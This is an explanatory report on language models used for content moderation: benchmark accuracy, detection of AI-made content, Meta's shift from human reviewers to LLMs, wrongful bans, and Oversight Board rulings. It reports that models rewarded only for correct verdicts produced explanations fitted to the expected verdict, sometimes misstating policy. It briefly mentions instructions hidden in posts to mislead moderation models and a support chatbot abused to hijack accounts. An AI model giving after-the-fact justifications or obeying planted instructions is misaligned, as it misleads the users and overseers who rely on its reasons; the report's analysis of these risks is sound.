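Bluesky's recall of 12% is lower than the 22% in Singh and colleagues' audit. A few posts probably dropped out between the audit and this comparison, since the recall figures in the table all fit a total of 24 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled three. With so few posts, the 95% interval for recall is about 47% to 82% for Gemini and about 4% to 31% for Bluesky. The models clearly caught more than Bluesky did, but how they rank against each other is much less certain.

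In a million posts with the same mix, Gemini would catch about 16,000 harmful posts, miss 8,000 and wrongly flag about 13,000 permitted ones. Bluesky's system would catch about 3,000 and wrongly flag few or none. Gemini's flags would help a platform choose posts for people to review, but a platform that removed every flagged post would remove nearly as many permitted posts as harmful ones. Bluesky could catch more harmful posts by lowering its thresholds, so part of the gap comes from its choice to label cautiously.

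Scores on the other groups are a weaker guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Gemini's F1 was 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but a check that flagged all of them would have scored 0.91. Gemini's precision was higher on the unlabelled lookalikes (80%) than on random posts (55%) because harmful posts were much more common among the lookalikes. Yet it wrongly flagged more than 10% of the permitted lookalikes, compared with about 1% of the permitted random posts.

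Examples had no clear advantage over written rules. They cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6, and they made Gemma about 6.5 times slower. Even with written rules, Gemma processed about 49 posts with images per minute, so that installation would need about two weeks for a million posts.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms, and with that list it flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which the human judges considered harmful. With Bluesky's rules it flagged about 4%, but on random posts it still did much worse than Llama 4, the general model it is based on. Shieldstral, trained to accept different policies, flagged a third of the random posts. Training a model to accept any policy, as CoPE's makers did, evidently doesn't ensure that it will apply a new one well.

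### Do the results carry over to AI-made content?

None of these experiments reports separate scores for AI-made content. An older study, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), tested eight checks on about 10,000 images, half of them real and half AI-made. Classifiers trained on real photographs did worse on AI-made images. For sexual content, the F1 of one such classifier, NSFW_Detector, fell from 0.78 on real images to 0.68 on AI-made ones. A classifier trained on AI-made images did better on them, with an F1 of 0.82 compared with 0.69 on real images.

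GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, averaged 0.71 on both halves, but its scores varied widely by subject. Its F1 was 0.56 for real hateful images and 0.25 for AI-made ones, while it did much better on AI-made political images than on real ones. Qu and colleagues traced many of the classifiers' errors to painterly styles and to grids of several small pictures. They confirmed this by adding those features to real images, which made the classifiers miss more of them. Both features were common in the AI images of the time and may matter less for today's photorealistic output.

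A newer test shows large gaps, though it included no real photographs for comparison. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people rate 1,500 images from five open generators, then ran three moderation systems on them. The table gives results for two of the systems, OpenAI's moderation tool and Amazon's Rekognition, at a threshold of 0.5. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random harmful image above a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

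| Type of harm | OpenAI precision | OpenAI recall | OpenAI AUC | Rekognition precision | Rekognition recall | Rekognition AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 93% | 69% | 0.94 | 94% | 63% | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 98% | 30% | 0.92 | 65% | 71% | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | 93% | 15% | 0.95 | 18% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Hate speech | 4% | 4% | 0.49 | 100% | 7% | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes | 5% | 8% | 0.47 | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |

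OpenAI's tool missed 85% of the self-harm images but ranked them very well, so a lower threshold would catch many more. No threshold would help with stereotypes. The tool has no category for hateful or stereotyped images, so the researchers had to use its highest score in any other category. A written policy could in principle fill such gaps, but the study didn't test a model with one.

A checker can agree with human judges on most content overall and still miss cases like these. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the best of three checkers agreed with human judges on 89.2% of 400 AI-made images and the worst on 59%.

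*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 passages written by six language models. A detector's score depended on which model wrote the text. Google's Perspective, for example, had an F1 of 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.62 on text from GPT-4. One reason was that GPT-4 often swore in passages that weren't hateful, and Perspective flagged many of them.

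*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models no longer produced any hate speech in response to the same prompts, so the hateful passages came mainly from small open models. The researchers also tested language-model review by having GPT-5 mini judge the original passages. It caught 92% of the hateful ones, and 82% of its flags were correct.

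### The same scores when violations are rare

Most of these test sets contain a far higher share of violations than a real platform does, so precision would be lower on ordinary traffic. In a test where half the items break the rule, 90% precision means nine correct flags for each wrong one. If only 1% of items break the rule, the same check makes 11 wrong flags for each correct one, a precision of about 8%. This matters for Liu and colleagues' results, many of which give recall at the threshold where precision is 90%. The next table converts other results in the same way, using an assumed share of violations for CoPE's test.

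| Check and test | Violations in test | Recall | Precision in test | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoPE, hate speech | 50% (assumed) | 93% | 89% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, AI-written hate speech | 46% | 92% | 82% | 5% |
| OpenAI, violent AI images | 34% | 69% | 93% | 21% |
| OpenAI, sexual AI images | 12% | 30% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 with written rules, random Bluesky posts | 2.4% | 67% | 55% | 33% |

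The last column assumes that error rates are the same on a platform as in the tests, which probably makes the first three checks look worse than they are. Permitted posts in a hate speech test often resemble hate speech, whereas most permitted posts on a platform are about something else. This difference may matter a lot, since Gemini had a much lower error rate on random posts than on lookalikes. The 80% for sexual images is also uncertain, because it appears to rest on a single wrong flag.

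### Other models, wordings and languages

On ModerationBench, the models usually agreed with one another, and each kept 95–96% of its verdicts when Majumdar and colleagues added or removed parts of the policy. But most posts are easy to judge, so enforcement can differ greatly even when overall agreement is high. If a model flags 8% of posts under a short policy and 4% under a detailed one, it may have changed its verdict on only 4% of all posts, but half of the posts flagged under the short policy would no longer be flagged.

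When Gemma and another open model, Qwen 3.5, reached different decisions, they also cited different rules. Gemma often labelled a post "rude" where Qwen cited an exception and allowed it. Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better, but the two researchers agreed with each other only a little more often than by chance.

The wording of the instructions also affects how well a model does. Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when they only asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own definitions. Chakrabarti and colleagues used this sensitivity to improve their policies. They had a language model paraphrase each policy, compared the labels from the two versions, and rewrote unclear passages until the F1 between the versions exceeded 0.9. At that threshold, nearly one flag in ten could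 still depend on the wording.

There is less evidence on languages other than English. CoPE's makers tested it only in US English. Becker and colleagues point to SEAHateCheck, a test for Southeast Asian languages in which detectors persistently failed on slang and implicit hate. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) cautioned that moderation models need to understand global languages, cultural context and coded expressions. High scores in English don't show that a model can do this.

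Accuracy also varies within English. When GPT-5 mini judged AI-written passages, its F1 score was 0.96 for passages about Christians, 0.76 for Black people and 0.75 for Asian people. Some of the gap may arise because the share of hateful passages differed between groups, and F1 tends to rise with that share. Even so, a platform couldn't tell from an overall score which users bear most of the errors.

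### Confidence and stated reasons

If a platform sends only low-confidence cases to people, the model's confidence needs to reflect its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The reasoning usually states the conclusion before the verdict, so the verdict token is almost certain even if the reasoning is wrong. Changing the confidence threshold therefore has very little effect on which cases people review.

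One remedy is to have the model reason several times and average the resulting probabilities. In Liu and colleagues' tests, four or five attempts gave most of the benefit, raising recall at 90% precision by about five percentage points, but every extra attempt takes more computing. Another remedy is to ask the model for a first verdict, then for answers to specific questions about the evidence, and then for a final verdict. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

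Even models designed to return probabilities directly aren't always reliable. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two such models, Jev and Laya, on five benchmarks, including a text version of ModerationBench. Jev's confidence was useful in several settings for deciding which verdicts people should review, but it wasn't consistently calibrated, meaning verdicts with 80% confidence weren't always right about 80% of the time. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding errors.

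Reasoning can improve a model's verdicts. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University describes tests in which language models mistook counterspeech for the hateful speech it quoted in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these errors.

But a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many had almost no content. Models that had been fine-tuned first kept writing well-organised explanations, but these increasingly served to justify the expected verdict and sometimes misstated the policy. Rewarding good reasoning helped, although another language model did some of the grading.

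Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma cited only about half of the 177 rules in its prompt. Some of the others may not have applied to any of the posts, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored them, but it does mean that a platform can't assume every sentence of its policy has an effect.

### What a prompt can't settle

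Huang objects to treating accuracy as the main test of a moderation model. In Huang's view, accuracy, speed and transparency are suitable standards for easy cases, but language models are slower and more expensive than older tools on those cases. A case is hard when facts are missing, a rule is vague, two rules conflict, or a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, an American may read "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur. Since reasonable people can disagree about hard cases, Huang would judge a platform by whether it gives good reasons and lets users take part in the process.

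Huang therefore sees more promise in using language models to separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, gather context for human reviewers and help users participate. The findings on confidence and stated reasons make the first two harder. A model that is confidently wrong won't send the case to a person, and an explanation written to fit a verdict doesn't justify it. Users may still believe the explanation. In research that Bernard describes, people trusted language models less than humans as moderators, but explaining decisions could increase their trust in the models. Accuracy also still matters for most users, because most cases are easy and a wrongful removal is no more acceptable when the mistake was easy to avoid.

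Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written prompt can't guarantee how a model will apply a rule. The platform's prompt is one of several layers of instructions, and the model's developer can give its own instructions priority. Users can also hide instructions in their posts to mislead the model. The same policy may produce different verdicts after the developer updates the model.

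Their other objection would apply even to a technically reliable model. Moderators discuss difficult posts, learn how their community uses language and revise the rules as norms change. If a model takes over, the community loses some of that knowledge, and people may start writing rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, since a model can't take responsibility for a mistake. Their position paper includes no experiment, but the effects of wording and the poor results of some safety models on ModerationBench support its technical argument.

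Human review also falls short of this ideal. Chakrabarti and Willner, both formerly of Facebook, and their colleagues point out that large platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. The platforms write detailed rules so that thousands of reviewers will reach the same verdict, but the reviewers still disagree. Replacing such a reviewer with a model removes less deliberation than replacing a volunteer moderator on Reddit, where communities write and interpret their own rules. Neumann and colleagues' second objection is therefore much stronger for self-governing communities than for centralised platforms.

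Written policies are also easier to change and test. A platform can run a new wording on old posts and see which verdicts change before any user is affected, while retraining classifiers or human reviewers can take months. Willner compared the older way of developing policies to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". Outsiders could inspect the wording too, but only if the platform publishes the prompt it actually uses. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may prefer to keep prompts secret so that users can't work around them.

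## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Meta now uses language models to review content on Facebook and Instagram, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. It announced in March 2026 that AI would take over much of its human reviewers' work, and by June language models were handling about half of review requests. The models review all kinds of content, so they may see a clip like the hospital one, but Meta publishes no separate figures for AI-made items. It has offered a few percentages from its own tests as evidence that the models do better than people.

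### From early tests to half of all reviews

In May 2025, Meta wrote that it was beginning to see language models outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It had previously paid companies such as Accenture to supply human moderators. Meta didn't specify the kind of AI in its announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as large language models.

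Meta said it would deploy the systems once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. The systems would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would continue to train and evaluate the systems and make the most difficult decisions.

The announcement included results from early tests. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and they helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. One system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Only the result for adult sexual solicitation compared the systems with human reviewers on both violations caught and mistakes made. The systems caught twice as much violating content as Meta's review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

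Three months later, in June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) gives the target as 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of 2026. The headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) wrongly presents this target as a share of staff. It is a share of review requests, and applies only to some categories. Older classifiers already made most moderation decisions. The language models took over cases that would otherwise have gone to people, so the reported half is a share of those cases and not of all decisions.

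Contractors lost work first, because Meta didn't renew its contracts with their companies, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Sources told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the models improved quality. Some employees warned that the rollout was too fast and had too little oversight.

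Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta has given two comparisons between language models and human reviewers. The second became public in June. Meta repeated it in July and again in November, when it attributed the numbers to "the latest tests".

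| | Announced in March | Given in June, July and November |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Adult sexual solicitation | Violating content in general |
| Violations found by models | Twice as much as review teams | 10% more than humans |
| Mistakes by models | Rate more than 60% lower | 13% fewer than humans, on average |

The 60% figure comes from a comparison on a single kind of violation, which Meta chose to announce, while the 13% figure is an average over an unspecified range of rules. The same model could produce both results, so the drop doesn't mean that the models got worse.

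It's unclear which model the second comparison describes. If the June figures came from tests of Gemini, either Muse Spark later produced exactly the same percentages or Meta was still quoting results for a model it had told staff to stop using.

Meta reports both of these comparisons without giving the human reviewers' error rate, the sample size, the source of the ground truth, the languages tested or the margin of error.

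Without the human error rate, nobody can tell how many mistakes the models make. A 13% reduction would leave 17.4 wrongful removals in every 100 if people made 20, but only 1.74 if they made two. The figures for violations found are a little more informative. If models and people judged the same posts and the models found 10% more violations, then people found at most 91% of them, since otherwise the models would have found more violations than there were. By the same reasoning, Meta's reviewers would have missed at least half of the solicitation. These limits don't apply if the models looked at more posts than the reviewers did, which may itself explain why the models found more violations.

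The sample size matters because 13% is a fairly small difference. Suppose Meta had checked 1,000 removals by people and 1,000 by models, and found 100 mistakes by people and 87 by models. The 95% confidence interval would run from nearly 40% fewer mistakes by the models to more than 10% more. Meta would need to check roughly 4,000 removals of each kind before the interval excluded no difference. A company of its size could easily do that once, but doing it for every rule in every language would be much harder, especially if it relies on the expert reviewers who, as Liu and colleagues reported, produce only a few hundred labels a week.

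To count human reviewers' mistakes, Meta must have compared their decisions with other decisions, presumably made by more experienced staff. According to heise, the models learned partly from human decisions on appeals. If Meta also used similar decisions as ground truth, the models were trained on the same standard they were tested against. This may be a real advantage, because appeal decisions are often better than first decisions. But the models would also learn any mistakes in the appeal decisions, and the test would count those mistakes as correct.

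An average can also hide large differences between rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose the totals are 300 million and just under 10 million, and human reviewers get 10% of each wrong. If models make 15% fewer mistakes on spam and 50% more on violence and incitement, total mistakes still fall from about 31 million to about 27 million, or 13%. Meta doesn't say how it weighted its average, or whether it included spam.

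Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It also doesn't say how accurate they are in each language. In an overall figure, good results in English could outweigh poor ones in languages with fewer posts.

### Fewer mistakes per removal, more mistakes in total

Even if Meta's figures are right, the number of wrongful removals could go up. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10 of every 100 removals. This is close to the 8–9% that Meta reports for all enforcement on Facebook and Instagram, by people and machines together. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the rate per removal, the models are wrong in 8.7 of every 100. The total then depends on how much the models remove:

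| Reviewer | Removals | Wrongful removals | Correct removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 100 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Models, same number of removals | 100 | 8.7 | 91.3 |
| Models, 10% more violations found | 108.4 | 9.4 | 99.0 |
| Models, 15% more removals | 115 | 10.0 | 105.0 |
| Models, 30% more removals | 130 | 11.3 | 118.7 |

If removals rise by more than about 15% (100/0.87 ≈ 115), more users have a permitted post taken down than before. If the models find 10% more violations, as in Meta's tests, wrongful removals fall by about 6%, less than half the advertised 13%.

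Meta acknowledges in its explanation of false positive volume that more enforcement at a stable precision produces more false positives. A large rise in removals is plausible, because Meta says the new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed, while a human team can review only a limited number of posts a day. The extra removals may still be worthwhile, since in the last row of the table 1.3 more wrongful removals come with nearly 29 more correct ones. That depends on the content, because mistakenly removing a drug advert does less harm than mistakenly removing a report from a war zone.

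Meta's regular reports give some idea of how accurate its removals were during the rollout. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. By the third quarter of 2025, before the March 2026 announcement, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, as quoted by Social Media Today. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

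Precision therefore barely changed on Facebook. On Instagram, the share of enforcement actions that were mistakes fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. This is the best public evidence in Meta's favour, though the figures combine decisions by language models, classifiers and people. Meta could also have raised precision by acting on fewer doubtful posts, as it said in January 2025 it would. If Meta's own labels are reliable, the new models probably didn't cause a large overall rise in the share of removals that were wrong.

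Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used the models to "close enforcement gaps". But Meta said in March that AI would also help it measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. The report's summary doesn't separate that effect from the effect of enforcement.

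### Account bans and the promise of human appeals

Meta's precision figures cover content, so they don't show how often it closes accounts by mistake. In the March announcement, Meta wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in its highest-risk decisions, and gave appeals against account bans as its first example. That could be true even if people only wrote the instructions for a model that decided every appeal.

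Several users who appealed to Meta in 2026 saw no sign that a person had reviewed their appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases that the New York Times reported in July. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. According to Notebookcheck, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March over fraud and deception, without naming the post at fault. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her that she couldn't request another review.

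Another user, Athenia Rodney, runs the group JuneteenthNY. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. By then more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

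Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had flagged, and cited the 13% and 10% figures for the new tools. If he is right, these bans are not evidence against the language models. But he did not say whether a person or a program rejected the appeals, which was the subject of Meta's March promise. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, though a week's delay is consistent with review by either a person or a program.

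A case from September is harder to reconcile with the promise. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident whose 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts Meta closed. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that offers enhanced support, but reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Meta referred The Canadian Press to a blog post about support that included an update on its AI assistant.

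Meta's reason for closing Ault's accounts is unknown. She found suspicious logins shortly beforehand and suspects an attempted hack, so Meta's software may have reacted to a real threat. Even if it did, a person with a key role in the appeal would have needed more than a few minutes to tell a hacked user from an offender.

In the summer of 2025, users in several countries reported waves of unexplained bans. Meta permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. It rejected her appeal and restored the account only after ABC News asked about it. These cases don't show that bans became more common after Meta adopted language models.

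Human review doesn't always correct such mistakes. In a 2025 case that the BBC reported and Slashdot summarised, a human moderator apparently reviewed a man's ban and upheld it. Meta later restored his account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same evidence may repeat the error, particularly if nobody tells the user which post to defend.

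The Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's bans in a June 2026 decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often can't appeal, or they find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). Users in the EU also have legal rights to appeal outside the company.

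Meta could give its AI support assistant more power to restore accounts, but this would also be risky. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's support chatbot to get into other people's Instagram accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. Human appeal reviewers can be fooled too, but someone would notice before it happened thousands of times.

### What employees, monitors and journalists found

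In October 2026 Meta faced complaints about its enforcement during elections. The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his reach. It cited automatic translations that had turned "future prisoner", a jibe at his opponent, into "future president". A week later Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action.

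Wallace reports that Meta largely blamed automated systems for these errors, but language-model review may not have caused them. A translation error is a different kind of mistake from a wrong policy check. In the No Kings case, Meta first cited unusually high rates of posting, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Neither explanation involves a model judging a post against a written rule.

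In Brazil, Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, but the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate and that Meta hadn't fully explained how its AI treated content about each. When the electoral court demanded proof of equal treatment, Meta listed 17 measures in its filing. If software restricted either campaign's advertising account, for example, a person would check the decision within two hours. Ault got no such review, but Meta can evidently provide one when the stakes are high enough.

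On 25 November the Guardian published interviews with Meta staff, who said that Meta's new AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one of them calling the change "really a mess". The employee had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

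Dupré writes that some of the remaining "skeleton teams" had half or two-thirds of their former staff. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), based on the same interviews, reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. The two-thirds figure therefore means a loss of one-third of staff in Dupré's account but two-thirds in bdnews24's.

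These employees can see failures that outsiders can't, and their complaints match those that other staff made to the Financial Times in June. The weakness in languages other than English fits the earlier finding that hate speech detectors failed on slang in Southeast Asian languages. But the employees are unnamed, some may fear for their jobs, and the people who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. The employees describe kinds of error but give no rate, so their accounts can't refute the claim of 13% fewer mistakes on average. Both could be true if the models do better on the many easy cases and worse on the difficult ones, while fewer people remain to correct the mistakes.

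Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the previous year's monthly rate. The group can count only the cases it learns about, so the total depends on how many people knew to contact it and how hard it looked. News coverage of wrongful bans could raise the total even if Meta closed no more accounts than before. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct, and the counts don't show which system made them. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many accounts of the same kind Meta left alone.

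Futurism, where Dupré works, reported that Meta left up AI-generated videos of physical child abuse, and of sexual abuse of girls and young women, even after users had reported them. Some showed coaches inappropriately touching young athletes. This is the only evidence in this section specifically about AI-made content. It concerns violations that Meta failed to remove, whereas most complaints about Meta concern wrongful removals.

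The videos show that Meta's process failed in serious cases, but not why it failed. A language model may have allowed them, an older classifier may have closed the reports, or a person may have made the mistake. Journalists look for failures, so the videos they find can't show what share of such videos Meta removes. Meta could show this by publishing how many reports of AI-made abuse it receives, who or what reviews them, and how often it removes the video.

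Meta repeated in a statement to the Guardian that the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations than people. It said users could appeal and called claims of political bias baseless. According to heise, critics inside the company had also complained in June that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected that criticism too.

Wallace also cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. The institute called relying mainly on such systems for oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". Testing before an election might not show how well Meta's systems would work during it, because a new slogan or rumour can change what a phrase means within days.

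### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board has been more hopeful about the change than Meta's employees. Its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in March in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the new models could protect users against wrongful removals and give them better explanations. They said the models could also find violations on a scale that human reviewers can't, improve moderation in languages with little training data and spare reviewers from some of the most disturbing content. The last benefit doesn't depend on the models being more accurate than people, since a platform might reasonably accept the same error rate if fewer workers had to watch videos of abuse.

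The co-chairs also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with sudden crises. They asked for regular audits based on the models' actual performance, and urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The percentages Meta has released since then don't break down performance by culture or conflict zone.

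On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language-model moderation. The inquiry will draw on "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's system, outside experts and public comments, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how platforms should handle appeals. It also asked how to test and audit these systems, including on images, video and audio.

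The access could help fill the gaps in Meta's figures. With error rates for each rule and language, the Board could check whether a 13% average hides poor results in some of them. With the appeal records, it could find out how often a person reads an appeal against a ban. But the Board hasn't said how much data it can see, or whether it can choose its own sample and have independent reviewers judge it. If it can only examine results that Meta has prepared, its report won't be an independent test, though it will still be better informed than outside criticism.

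Confidentiality may also limit what the Board can publish. It plans to produce guidance for the whole industry, which could recommend good practices without giving any error rates for Meta. The Board gave no publication date in October and doesn't appear to have released any findings by early December.

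## Three Oversight Board rulings on AI-made videos

The Board's inquiry may eventually produce broad evidence about Meta's checks. Three of its 2026 rulings each deal with one AI-made video on Facebook, and Meta had to tell the Board what its systems did with each video. The Board is independent but relies on Meta for money, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's wider recommendations, but it must respond to them within 60 days.

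One video showed fake war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. Another falsely showed a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees, and a third mocked a young Muslim woman who campaigns on health. Users reported all three videos, but Meta's systems sent none of the reports to a human reviewer. The Board overturned Meta's decision each time.

### Meta's three labels

After the Board criticised its handling of the altered Biden video, Meta promised to label more AI-made content and to use more prominent labels where the risk was high, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*. Meta now has three labels, but the Board complained in its Haifa ruling, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, that users can find a detailed description of them only in the Board's decisions.

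| Label | When it applies | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | The file has a standard AI mark, or the uploader discloses AI use | Software |
| High Risk | There are reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important | Meta's in-house policy teams |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | Meta's in-house policy teams |

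At the time of the Haifa ruling, Meta's software could recognise AI marks only in still images. A video or audio recording got the AI Info label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the post to the policy team. Meta requires uploaders to disclose AI use in realistic video and audio, but its software couldn't check those formats, so it was relying on uploaders' honesty.

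Uploaders who don't disclose their use of AI risk little. Meta told the Board that it penalises only repeated failures to disclose, and only after escalation. It may then show the user's posts to fewer people or temporarily suspend some account features, though it hadn't published any of this.

High Risk labels always require escalation, so a post that no person reviews can't get one. The label doesn't reduce a post's reach on Facebook, although users who try to reshare the post may see a warning. A "false" rating from one of the independent fact-checkers Meta works with outside the United States can reduce its reach.

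### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of wrecked buildings and plumes of smoke, with text presenting it as live from Haifa. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video got more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated.

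Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's systems didn't rank any of the reports high enough for human review. The reports may not have helped much to identify the problem. The user who later appealed to the Board complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" but didn't clearly indicate that they knew the video was fake. A ranking system that counts such complaints can detect that people object to a post, but not that the post is deceptive.

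One automated check, a misinformation classifier, did work. It put the video in a queue for fact-checkers on the day of the upload, but none of them rated it. The Oversight Board said this wasn't unusual, because Meta flags more possible misinformation than fact-checkers can review. The same thing had happened with a manipulated protest video from the Philippines that about 100,000 users saw, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. In that case Meta at least reduced the video's visibility outside the United States. Some of Meta's systems demote a post while it waits for a fact-checker and others don't, depending partly on the country and language.

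Meta could also have reused a rating from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which had already found a very similar TikTok video to be false and AI-generated. Meta's software copies fact-checkers' ratings to identical and nearly identical posts, but the Board suspected that the text added to the Facebook version had made it too different to match. The Board wants Meta to extend ratings to a broader range of very similar videos, which would probably have caught this one. However, with looser matching, the software might also put a "false" rating on a news report that shows the video to debunk it.

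Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries but left its automated models and thresholds unchanged. Lowering the thresholds in 2023 had led to many wrongful removals, so there was a case for leaving them alone. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped with the Haifa video, because the classifier had already flagged it, and flagging more posts would only have lengthened the fact-checkers' queue.

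The Board announced the case in November 2025, five months after the war. In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta justified leaving the video up by citing its removal rule, which covers misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta's policy staff reviewed the video only after the Board selected it, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent. By that reasoning, delaying a review reduces what Meta has to do about a post.

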